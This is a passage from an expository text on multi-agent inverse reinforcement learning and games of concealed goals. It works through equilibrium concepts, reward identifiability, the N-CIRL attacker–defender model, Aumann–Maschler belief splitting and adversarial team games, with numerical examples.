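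Experiments with people give some support to the idea of a steady human and a quick machine. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on a machine pursuing a different goal. When the machine adapted slowly, play ended near the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted fast, play moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which was better for the human. People found good responses without a prescribed algorithm, although they controlled only one number and had constant feedback.

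The roles reversed in another experiment with 20 other people. The machine reacted to each movement according to a rule that was fixed within a trial, and between trials it adjusted the rule to lower its own cost. Chasnov and colleagues found that people still responded well to the rule they faced, but over the trials the machine steered them to the outcome best for itself, at their expense.

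## Inferring goals from several agents who respond to one another

An assistant that starts work in a restaurant kitchen may have to learn from several cooks who have their own goals and react to one another. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning studies how an observer can infer every agent's reward function in such a group. The agents play a Markov game among themselves, and the observer sees the states and actions but not the rewards. None of the agents is trying to teach or mislead the observer.

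With a single cook, the observer could assume that the behaviour was optimal. In a group, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the observer has to assume that the policies form an equilibrium.

### Why one player's behaviour isn't enough

Suppose Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. The table gives Row's reward first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
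| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

For every pair of choices, one player would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Row randomises only if Up and Down are equally good, which requires 2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3. Column randomises only if 1 − p = p, so p = 1/2.

Each player's rewards therefore determine how often the other player chooses each action. If Row's reward of 2 rises to 4, Column plays Left only one fifth of the time, while Row still plays Up half the time.

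An observer who studies Row alone sees Row play Up and Down equally often and may infer that Row doesn't care. If Column then started playing Left every time, this observer would expect Row to keep playing both equally often, but Row would switch to Up permanently.

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) explains when an observer can treat the other agents as part of the environment. In a stock market with many traders, the others' actions largely cancel out, so the simplification is reasonable. It fails if a few large traders dominate the market and watch each other.

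Studying both players helps, but it doesn't fully reveal what they want. Suppose Row instead gets 2 at (Down, Left) and 1 at (Up, Right). Row is again indifferent when q = 1/3, so the same frequencies are an equilibrium of this game too, but Row and Column want the same two outcomes. From the frequencies alone, the observer can't tell whether they are opponents or partners who are failing to coordinate.

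### Choosing a solution concept

The observer also has to know in advance which kind of equilibrium the agents are playing because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the actions don't reveal it. In 2018 they worked out five variants of the problem for two players. One uses correlated equilibrium, in which the players may follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying it. The last column shows what an observer would conclude after seeing two cooks both make soup.

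| Variant | Assumed behaviour | Conclusion if both make soup |
|---|---|---|
| uCS | The players maximise the sum of their rewards | No other combination has a higher total |
| uCE | They play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total | Neither gains by switching alone, and no other correlated equilibrium has a higher total |
| uNE | They play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Neither gains by switching alone, and no other Nash equilibrium has a higher total |
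| advE | They play a Nash equilibrium in which nobody loses if the other player deviates | Neither gains by switching alone, and neither loses if the other switches |
| cooE | They play a Nash equilibrium that gives each player their highest possible reward | Each likes this outcome at least as much as any other |

An observer who assumes the wrong equilibrium will infer the wrong rewards. In the earlier game with the commission, soup gave the human 10 and the assistant 6, and salad gave the reverse. An observer who sees them make soup and assumes cooE will conclude that the assistant likes soup best, although it prefers salad. An observer who assumes advE will conclude that the human would lose nothing if the assistant alone switched to salad, although the human's reward would fall from 10 to 0.

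For uCS, advE and cooE, Lin and colleagues derived linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy, then chose the rewards with the highest prior probability from those that satisfy them. For uCE and uNE, their inequalities ensure only that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium, not that it is the best one, so they preferred rewards under which that behaviour comes close to the highest total that cooperation could achieve. They state that uCS, uCE and uNE each have a unique solution in every game, but the commission game is a counterexample, since soup and salad both give a total of 16.

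All five variants assume that the players make no mistakes. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this assumption with the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. To define it, they imagine players who take turns reconsidering their actions. Player i chooses aᵢ with probability

P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) ∝ exp(λ rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

where a₋ᵢ stands for the others' current actions. After many turns, the probabilities of the various combinations of actions settle down, and these long-run probabilities are the equilibrium. The parameter λ plays the same role as β does for a Boltzmann-rational human. In games with several steps, the value of an action takes the place of its immediate reward. An observer can then look for the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most probable, and Yu and colleagues used neural networks to do this in games too large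 for the earlier methods.

### Many games fit one equilibrium

Later work identifies the set of rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, without picking one. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) call this the feasible set in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and show how varied its rewards can be in a stag hunt, a game where two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can also catch a hare alone.

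If both hunt the stag, the observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. One feasible set of rewards is 2 each if both hunt the stag, −10 each if both hunt hare, and −1 for the stag hunter and 2 for the hare hunter if they choose differently. Under these rewards, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, but so is one hunting the stag while the other hunts hare. In the true game, the lone stag hunter would switch to hare.

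Different equilibria of a game can have different values, unlike a single agent's optimal policies, and the inferred rewards can create equilibria that the true game doesn't have. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, even if the observer knows the agents' policies exactly, for any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set there is a game in which agents trained on that reward can settle on bad policies. One of the agents could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) in the true game by deviating from these policies. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no agent can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the error is as large as possible up to a constant factor.

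The observer could instead require the inferred rewards to explain every equilibrium of the true game. But it would then have to see all of them, and even computing one is intractable in general.

### What mistakes reveal

Freihaut and Ramponi also study players who make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player is Boltzmann-rational and responds to the others' average behaviour. With β = 1, Row plays Up 59 per cent of the time in the 2×2 game and Column plays Left 45.5 per cent of the time. If Row's reward of 2 rises to 4, Row plays Up 72 per cent of the time. Unlike in the exact equilibrium, Row's behaviour depends on Row's own rewards.

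An observer who knows β can calculate that Up is better than Down for Row by

ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36

on average, given how often Column plays Left. But many rewards have this average. Suppose Row gets 1 at (Down, Left), 1.5 at (Up, Right) and nothing otherwise. The average advantage of Up is then 0.545 × 1.5 − 0.455 × 1 ≈ 0.36, so the players behave in the same way, although they now want the same outcomes.

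Freihaut and Ramponi prove that this limit is general. In each state, Row's reward has a separate value for every combination of Row's and Column's actions, but Row's behaviour provides only one number for each of Row's actions. In their experiments with simple games, rewards inferred from noisy play were closer to the truth than those inferred from exact equilibria, and the inferred rewards created no pure equilibria that the true game lacked. The 2×2 example shows that this can happen, since the true game has no pure equilibrium and the alternative has two.

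They also treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, but a game can have more than one. In the shared-reward game, where soup gives 10 and salad 6, both players almost always make soup in one noisy equilibrium at β = 1 and almost always make salad in another.

The observer can recover the full reward, up to a constant, if the reward is the sum of a part that depends on Row's action and a part that depends on Column's, and if the observer sees sufficiently different environments or opponents. The first condition rules out games like the 2×2 example, in which Row's better action depends on what Column does.

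### How much the observer has to see

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, calculate how many rounds an observer needs to estimate the feasible set in a two-player game with one step. If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no number is enough in the worst case. Suppose Column always plays Left. If Row never plays Up, Up may be much worse than Down, but if Row plays Up even once in a million rounds, the two must be equally good. However many rounds the observer watches, Row might play Up too rarely for the observer to tell these cases apart.

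The problem becomes solvable if the players use each of their actions with probability at least π_min or not at all. With n actions per player, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, the required number of rounds is of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the time it takes to see every action that the players use. For example, an action with probability 0.001 needs about 4,600 rounds to have a 99 per cent chance of appearing. The second term is the time it takes to estimate the frequencies.

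The observer can avoid the condition on rare actions by allowing the players to fall short of a best response by up to α. For small ε, the required number of rounds is then of order (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so reducing α tenfold requires ten times as many rounds. More data lets the observer estimate the feasible set more accurately but doesn't make the set smaller.

Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the samples needed to infer goals in a Markov game. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, which rises quickly as players are added. If each player has five actions, there are 25 joint actions for two players and almost ten million for ten.

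To narrow down the rewards themselves, the observer needs to see the agents in different circumstances. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study a firm that decides whether to enter a market while rivals make the same decision. If there are M states and B combinations of rivals' actions, the observer must see the firm face at least

⌈(MB − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

different rival policies to determine its payoffs up to a constant. The brackets mean rounding up. It must also see at least two different sets of transition probabilities. With one rival that either enters or stays out, three policies are needed. With ten such rivals and 2,000 states, the number is 1,025, but only 12 if the rivals' effects simply add up.

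Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Three policies in which the rival enters with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can be enough in theory, but the observer would need an enormous amount of data to learn anything from them. If the differences between the policies shrink by a factor of ten, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly.

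Liu and Lin illustrate this with American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active 95 per cent of the time on the routes they studied, so its behaviour varied little. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an uncertainty about six times as large as the whole range of observed behaviour.

### Watching people in different groups

People in a group may also care about each other's success, or resent it. A cook who keeps blocking the pot may dislike soup, or may dislike the colleague who is making it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving agent i in a group of n the reward

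Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself and λᵢ is its altruism. A selfish agent has λᵢ = 0, and a spiteful one has a negative λᵢ. The agents know each other's rewards, and λᵢ stays the same whoever they work with.

If the agents play a noisy equilibrium, an observer who sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups can determine the agent's altruism λᵢ exactly and its own reward rᵢ up to a constant. In a single group, a wrong guess about what the cooks want for themselves can hide a wrong guess about one cook's altruism, but the same guesses will not explain how that cook behaves with other colleagues.

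Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this in a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful cooks working two at a time. Every method got 1,000 recordings. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner whose altruism they could set. In the table, lower scores are better, and random guessing would score about 1.

| Error in | Their method, three pairs | Their method, one pair | Earlier method, one pair |
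|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Cooks' own rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Benefit to the AI's partner | 0.025 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, making the AI more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes made the partner worse off, because the AI was promoting the wrong rewards. The simulated cooks followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real cooks.

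### Agents who are still learning

An observer may not need to change the group if the agents themselves are changing. Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, infer rewards from agents who haven't reached an equilibrium. Each agent estimates the value Q(s,a) of its actions against the others' current policies. Then all of them update at once to

π_new(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

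where α now measures how random the agents are. An observer who sees two consecutive policies, π and π_new, can calculate

R(s,a) = α ln π_new(a|s) + αγ E[ D(π(·|s′) ‖ π_new(·|s′)) ]

The first term measures how much the agent values each action, including what it expects to happen later. The second term removes the value of what happens later, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how much the policy has changed in the next state s′. The result is the agent's reward averaged over the others' actions. It is correct except for the same state bonuses that can't be inferred from a single agent's behaviour.

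Each update gives the observer an average payoff against a different opponent policy. Suppose Row and Column start the 2×2 game by choosing at random, and α = 1. Row averages 1 from Up and 0.5 from Down, so Row's next policy plays Up 62 per cent of the time. Column is indifferent at first, but after Row's change plays Left only 44 per cent of the time. Row then reduces Up to 58 per cent.

Let x be Row's gain from playing Up instead of Down when Column plays Left, and y the same gain when Column plays Right. The logarithms of Row's odds of playing Up are 0.5 after the first update and 0.32 after the last, which gives

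0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
0.44x + 0.56y = 0.32

The solution is x = 2 and y = −1, so Row prefers Up when Column plays Left and Down when Column plays Right. The noisy equilibrium gave the observer only one such equation, which is why a game with shared interests also fitted. But even from the learning steps, the observer can't tell whether Row likes it when Column plays Left, because that preference doesn't affect what Row does.

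The drawback is that the observer has to know how the agents learn. Caliskan and colleagues expect their method to work with similar learning algorithms such as PPO, but they tested it only on agents that follow the rule above.

In Caliskan and colleagues' experiments, two agents moved around a 3 × 3 grid towards a goal in one corner. In the first version, they also tried to avoid each other. In the second, one tried to stay close while the other tried to get away. After ten updates, the average correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.54 in the first version and 0.44 in the second. They call these correlations high, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. When they compared the inferred rewards with the rewards from the other version, the correlations were still 0.40 and 0.32, so much of the agreement came from what the two versions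 have in common.

*DIML* (2026) also uses the behaviour of agents who are still learning, but it infers the shared rules that turn their actions into payoffs, not each agent's private reward.

### Learning by joining in

An assistant that plays alongside the people it is learning about can see how they respond when it changes its policy. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that knows its own reward and plays with an expert whose reward it doesn't know. The two rewards can be related in any way. The learner computes an equilibrium from its current estimates and plays its part in it. It then adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward to make the expert's observed responses as probable as possible, and adjusts its own policy to earn more reward.

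The table compares the learner's total reward in two simulated tasks. In the StarCraft battle, the learner and the expert share a reward. In the navigation task, a robot and a human have partly conflicting goals.

| Method | StarCraft battle | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both players know the rewards | 19.01 | −20.22 |
| Interactive learning | 18.87 | −21.09 |
| Learner assumes a shared reward | 18.94 | −54.20 |
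| Learner ignores mutual influence | 17.56 | −101.45 |

Assuming a shared reward, as CIRL does, worked well when the players did share one but led to much worse results when they didn't. Mao and colleagues describe the results with known rewards as the best achievable. But in another game with partly conflicting goals, the learner and the expert both earned more when the learner wrongly assumed a shared reward than when both knew the true rewards.

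## An opponent who knows the goal and hides it

Unlike the agents in the previous section, an intruder in a computer network has a reason to mislead the observer, because a defender who knew what the intruder was after could protect the right machines. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this situation by reversing one of the two payoffs in a CIRL game. The player who knows the goal is now an attacker, and the player who has to infer it is a defender who loses whatever the attacker gains. The paper mentions a real case of such concealment, Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in France in 1944.

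### The game with reversed payoffs

A non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (N-CIRL) game has almost the same ingredients as a CIRL game:

M = ⟨S, {A, D}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Here A and D are the actions of the attacker and the defender. At each step the attacker receives the reward R(s, a, d, s′; θ), where s′ is the next state, and the defender receives the negative of that reward. The game otherwise follows the rules of CIRL, with the attacker in place of the human and the defender in place of the assistant, so only the attacker sees θ.

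The defender still lacks only one fact, the attacker's goal θ, but a coordinator can no longer plan for both sides. In the cooking game, the coordinator could prescribe "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", and the human would comply because they benefited when the assistant knew the goal. An attacker would break any agreement that required it to reveal θ. A coordinator that maximised the attacker's reward would tell the defender to leave the doors open, and one that minimised it would tell the attacker not to attack.

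A Nash equilibrium therefore replaces the optimal policy pair. The game has a value because it is zero-sum and discounted and its sets are finite. The value is the expected discounted reward that the attacker can guarantee against any defender, and the defender can keep any attacker from getting more.

### Using a secret gives it away

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of such games in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains it with one of their simple examples. There are two equally likely states, and only the attacker knows which one is real. In every round, the attacker chooses Up or Down while the defender chooses Left or Right. The table shows the attacker's reward.

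| | State one: Left | State one: Right | State two: Left | State two: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one round, the attacker should play Up in state one and Down in state two. The defender has to guess, so the attacker earns 1/2 on average.

If the game continues with the same state, this policy does poorly. The attacker's first action reveals the state, so from then on the defender plays Right in state one or Left in state two, and the attacker earns nothing more.

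The attacker can instead ignore the state and flip a coin in every round. Whichever side the defender chooses, the attacker scores only if the state rewards that side and the coin picks the right row, which happens 1/4 of the time. Over ten rounds, the attacker earns 0.5 in total by revealing the state in the first round and 2.5 by ignoring it throughout. Ignoring it for nine rounds and using it in the last earns 2.75, because the defender has no later round in which to benefit from knowing the state.

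In the long run, the attacker can't secure more than 1/4 per round. An attacker who didn't know the state would earn just as much, so knowing it gives no advantage here if the game goes on forever.

### Revealing part of the secret

Sometimes the attacker does best to reveal a little. In another of Renault's examples, the defender has three choices:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State one, Up | 4 | 0 | 2 |
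| State one, Down | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State two, Up | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State two, Down | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the attacker reveals the state, the defender plays Middle in state one and Left in state two, and the attacker earns 0. If the attacker ignores the state, the defender plays Right, and the attacker again earns 0 on average.

Suppose the attacker instead picks a row at random before the first round and then always plays it. It picks Up with probability 3/4 in state one and 1/4 in state two. A defender who sees Up then assigns probability 3/4 to state one. On average, the defender loses 3 by playing Left, 1 by playing Middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 by playing Right. The same holds after Down with the states exchanged, so the attacker secures an average of 1 per round.

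Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both examples. Let p be the defender's probability for state one, and let u(p) be the value of a round if the attacker ignores the state. The long-run value per round is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is at least u everywhere. The attacker can achieve this value by splitting the defender's belief, which means sending a random signal that moves the belief from p to one of several new values that average to p. The attacker then earns the average of u at those values. In the three-column game, u is 0 at p = 1/2 but 1 at both 1/4 and 3/4, so splitting raises the value from 0 to 1. In the two-column game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so splitting doesn't help.

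The attacker can't beat cav u in the long run because the defender's belief p can move only a limited amount. If the two states are equally likely at first, the bound in Renault's proof implies that p changes by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds. Over 100 rounds, that is an average of at most five percentage points per round. Once the belief has nearly stopped changing, the attacker must be playing almost the same way in both states, and so earns little more than u at that belief.

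### The attacker's calculation

N-CIRL adds a changing state s and a discount factor to these games. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem of Rosenberg from 1998 to write the value as a recursion:

v(s, b) = max over π_A, min over π_D of E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ v(s′, b′) ]

The expectation E averages over the goal θ (drawn from b), both players' actions and the next state. The next belief is

b′(θ) = b(θ) π_A(a|s,θ) / Σ_ϑ b(ϑ) π_A(a|s,ϑ)

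This is close to the coordinator's Bellman equation, except that a random rule π_A replaces the prescription and the defender now minimises. The attacker knows θ but still tracks the defender's belief b, because it determines how much the secret is still worth. Here v is concave in b, so the attacker loses on average when the defender learns. In a POMDP, by contrast, information helps the planner on average because the value is convex in the belief.

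The two-column game with two rounds and no discounting shows how the recursion works. Suppose that in the first round the attacker plays the row that can score with probability x, where x is at least 1/2. The attacker earns x/2 in that round. The defender then assigns probability x to the state that the action suggests, so the last round is worth 1 − x. The total is

x/2 + 1 − x = 1 − x/2

which is largest at x = 1/2. The attacker should flip a coin in the first round and use the secret in the second, for a total of 3/4.

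### The defender's allowances

The defender can't use this recursion, because the formula for b′ contains the attacker's policy and the attacker has no reason to disclose it. The human and the assistant in a CIRL game can agree on their policies before the game, so they don't have this problem.

A defender who assumes that the attacker follows its equilibrium policy can let the attacker earn more than the game's value. In the two-round game, an attacker following that policy flips a coin in the first round, so the defender's belief stays at 1/2 and Left and Right look equally good in the last round. But if the defender chooses by coin flip in both rounds, an attacker in state one can play Up twice and earn 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, compared with the game's value of 3/4.

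To hold every attacker to 3/4, the defender can track how much an attacker in each state may still earn. Both amounts start at 3/4, which is what an attacker in either state earns in equilibrium. In the first round, the defender flips a coin to choose Left or Right. If the attacker plays Up, an attacker in state one has earned 1/2 on average and has 1/4 left, while an attacker in state two has earned nothing and still has 3/4. The defender then plays Left with probability 1/4 in the last round, which lets them earn exactly these remaining amounts. After Down, the defender plays Left with probability 3/4. No attacker can then earn more than 3/4 in total on average, and the defender doesn't need to know the state, only the attacker's first move.

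Zhang and colleagues do this for general N-CIRL games with an auxiliary game, the dual game. (The original game is then the primal game.) In the dual game, the attacker chooses θ itself and receives an extra payment ζ(θ), which can be negative. The vector ζ has one entry for each possible goal and takes the place of the belief. In the example, its entries are the allowances with a minus sign: (−3/4, −3/4) at the start and (−1/4, −3/4) after Up. The dual game's value satisfies

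w(s, ζ) = min over π_D, ξ of max over (θ, a) of { ζ(θ) + E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ( w(s′, ξₐₛ′) − ξₐₛ′(θ) ) ] }

where E now averages over the defender's action and the next state. Along with its own policy, the defender chooses the vector ξₐₛ′ that it will use next if it sees action a and state s′. With the right starting vector, the defender's equilibrium policy in the dual game is also an equilibrium policy in the original game.

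### Approximating both values

Beliefs and allowances can take infinitely many values, so a program can't calculate v and w for all of them. Zhang and colleagues adapted point-based value iteration, a standard approximate method for POMDPs that calculates values at a limited number of beliefs. The usual version requires a model of how observations depend on the planner's actions, which here would require the opponent's policy.

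The NC-PBVI algorithm stores beliefs with their estimated values. At each stored belief, it solves a linear program to find the attacker's randomized policy with the highest reward against the defender's most damaging reply. It uses the solution to generate new beliefs, adds them to its list, and repeats the process. A second set of linear programs does the same for the defender's vectors.

The algorithm interpolates between stored points. Suppose it has stored long-run values for the two-column game of 0 at belief p = 0, 1/4 at p = 1/2 and 0 at p = 1. It would then estimate 1/8 at p = 1/4, where the true value is 3/16. The interpolation is cautious for both players because it underestimates what the attacker can secure in the original game and overestimates what the attacker can get in the dual game.

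### A thief and a guard

Zhang and colleagues compare N-CIRL with learning from records in an example about a thief and a guard. Both choose between a museum and a gallery on each of two nights. A theft is worth θ at the museum and 1 − θ at the gallery, and the guard's presence halves the thief's chance of success. Records of earlier thefts suggest that θ = 1/3, but for this thief θ = 2/3.

A guard who trusts the records protects the gallery on both nights, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum each night, for a total of 4/3. In the paper's alternative, the guard flips a coin on the first night, sees the thief at the museum, and guards the museum on the second night. The thief then earns 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

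This play isn't an equilibrium, however, because the thief would do better to deceive the guard. By visiting the gallery first, the thief earns only 1/4 that night, but the guard then protects the gallery and leaves the museum open. The thief's total is 1/4 + 2/3 = 11/12.

If the guard initially considers θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3 equally likely, in equilibrium the thief chooses a place by coin flip on the first night and goes to the preferred place on the second. The guard also chooses by coin flip on the first night. On the second, the guard has a 7/8 chance of going to the place the thief visited on the first night and a 1/8 chance of going to the other. The table compares the thief's total rewards.

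| Guard's policy | Thief's policy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts records that are wrong | Goes to the museum twice | 1.33 |
| Follows the thief's first choice | Visits the gallery first | 0.92 |
| Equilibrium | Equilibrium | 0.875 |
| Follows the thief's first choice | Goes to the museum twice | 0.83 |
| Trusts records that are right | Goes to the museum twice | 0.67 |

The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction, since even a deceptive thief earns much less against a guard who adapts than against one with outdated records. But accurate records would help the guard more than learning from scratch. A guard who partly trusts the records could start with a prior that favours the recorded goal.

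### Defending a simulated network

The researchers tested NC-PBVI on randomly generated networks of 6 to 10 nodes, with 20 networks of each size. The smallest size had 8 states and the largest had 64. The attacker tries to move from node to node, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 unless the defender blocks that connection for the round. The attacker has one of ten possible goals, which differ in how much each node is worth. A game lasts as many rounds as the network has nodes.

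The baseline defender inferred a goal from records of earlier attacks and played the equilibrium policy for that goal, but the real attacker usually had a different goal. Attackers earned less on average against the N-CIRL defender than against the baseline.

This is a lenient test, because the baseline defender is certain of a goal that is usually wrong and never reconsiders it. The experiment does not compare N-CIRL with a defender who uses the records as a prior and then learns during the attack. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one reviewer also wrote that the advantage in the submitted version was not obvious, because the baseline's results varied widely and many were better than N-CIRL's.

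Zhang and colleagues note that a defender who learns during the attack may give the attacker more opportunity to deceive. They believe the defender still gained because the attacker must eventually pursue its real goal, which reveals it. This is plausible for games with a deadline, like theirs. Without a deadline, the attacker in the two-column game can hide its knowledge forever, but then it earns no more than an attacker who knows nothing.

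The games were small but computationally demanding. On the largest networks, each player had 676 actions, giving 456,976 combinations per round. The researchers measured running times on one desktop processor but did not analyse how the time grows with the size of the game, although a reviewer had requested this.

Another reviewer thought it odd to call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because the algorithm uses no data from actual play. It computes both policies from the rules of the game, and the defender learns only by applying its policy to what the attacker does.

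### Hiding a play in football

Later work solves much larger games by limiting how many actions the players have to consider. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the players move continuously through space. It proves that if there are I possible goals, the informed player has an equilibrium policy that randomises among at most I actions at any point, even if infinitely many are available. The uninformed player needs at most I + 1.

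The reason is the same splitting of beliefs as in Aumann and Maschler's theorem. With two goals, the belief is a single number. The best split needs only two new values, so two actions are enough to produce them.

Ghimire and colleagues applied this to American football with 11 players on each side. The offence knows whether it will run with the ball or throw it, and the defence does not. With ten time steps and only ten values for each player's movement in each direction, an ordinary game tree would have a size of about 10⁴⁴⁰. The theorem limits the offence's tree to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches and the defence's to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A laptop solved the game in under 30 minutes. In the solution, the offence moves the same way for both plays during the first half second and only then commits to one.

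Ghimire and colleagues note that the informed player in a repeated game needs to reveal information only once, at the start, but can do so several times in a game with movement. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes an early case that Hexner solved exactly. An evader tries to finish as close as possible to a secret target, while a pursuer infers the target and tries to keep the evader away from it.

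These results hold only when no random disturbances affect the players' movements. With such disturbances, the informed player can no longer control the opponent's belief exactly, and the equations give only a bound on the value.

### Misleading an observer who suspects nothing

Concealment is easier if the observer doesn't expect it. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how a decision-maker can spoil an observer's inference by making slightly worse decisions. In their example, a target sends a radar signals that determine what the radar tries to maximise, and uses the radar's responses to infer the limits on what the radar can do. The radar is hiding these limits rather than its goal, but the same idea applies to goals.

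The observer looks for limits under which all the responses would be optimal. It does this with a set of inequalities, and limits that satisfy them by a wide margin seem more credible. The radar wants its true limits to satisfy them only narrowly. It responds as if its limits γₖ had slightly different values γ̃ₖ, which it chooses to minimise

Σₖ (γ̃ₖ − γₖ)²

subject to the condition that the margin is at most 1 − η times what it would be without masking. With η = 0, the radar responds normally. With η = 1, its true limits no longer pass the test with any margin to spare. More masking requires larger departures from the normal limits, so the radar has to trade performance against secrecy.

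The observer in this model uses a fixed method and never suspects that the radar is masking anything. An observer who suspected masking could interpret the responses differently, and the radar would have to anticipate this. Pattanayak and colleagues leave that game to later research.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) is closer to N-CIRL in what the agent hides. The agent conceals which of several known reward functions is its own from an observer who sees it perform the task once.

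### What the defender has to know beforehand

The defender's guarantee in N-CIRL covers only the goals in Θ, each of which has an entry in the vector ζ. If an attacker has a goal that the designers didn't list, ζ has no entry for it, and the guarantee doesn't limit the attacker's reward.

Both players must also know the defender's starting belief. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* examines a repeated game in which the informed player, here the attacker, knows the true payoffs but is unsure what the defender believes about them. Such a game may have no value, meaning that the most the attacker can guarantee is less than the lowest amount the defender can hold the attacker to. A game with a known prior may also have no value if the payoff is more complicated than the average reward. For a broad class of payoffs that depend only on what happens in the long run, Bar Castellon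 Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) prove that the attacker can still secure the concave value, but they give an example in which the defender can't prevent the attacker from getting more.

The assumption of exactly opposed interests is also strong. A guard whose reward is the negative of the thief's would be content if the museum burned down, because the thief would get nothing. Real guards and thieves would both rather keep the paintings intact. In *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, Pęski studies a less extreme conflict, in which the uninformed player knows its own payoffs and cares about the secret only because it affects the other player's behavior.

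*Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) allows many robots with partly conflicting aims, each with private information. The solution concept is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every player best-responds given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so a defender who computes one equilibrium is not guaranteed its payoff if the attacker follows another.

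## A human and an assistant facing an adversary together

Suppose a security engineer knows which server holds the valuable data, an assistant can move or protect files, and an intruder reads the messages between them. The engineer and the assistant want the same outcome, but the intruder also learns whatever the engineer teaches the assistant.

Game theorists model such situations as adversarial team games, in which the members of a team share one payoff and the adversary receives its negative. Their research deals with bridge, colluding poker players and security patrols rather than CIRL, and the private information is usually a hand of cards rather than a goal. It is relevant to CIRL because the coordinator, the imagined planner who sees only what all team members see, can also be used when the team has an opponent.

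### Two teammates and one opponent

Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices. The team gets 1 if the teammates choose the same side and the adversary chooses the other side, and 0 otherwise.

In one Nash equilibrium of this game, all three choose left. The team always gets 0, yet neither teammate can do better by switching to right alone, because the two would no longer match. If both switched, they would win every time. Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing policy, which is too weak a condition for teammates who can plan together. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a team's worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than its best, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1.

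A team-maxmin equilibrium gives the team the highest payoff it can guarantee if its members randomise independently. Let x and y be the probabilities that the two teammates choose left. The team wins with probability xy if the adversary chooses right and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the adversary chooses left, so it can secure

max over x, y of min{ xy, (1 − x)(1 − y) } = 1/4, at x = y = 1/2

This is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team, but the teammates fail to match half the time. They can avoid that with a shared secret coin. If both go left on heads and right on tails, they always match, and an adversary who can't see the coin picks the other side half the time, so the team gets 1/2 on average.

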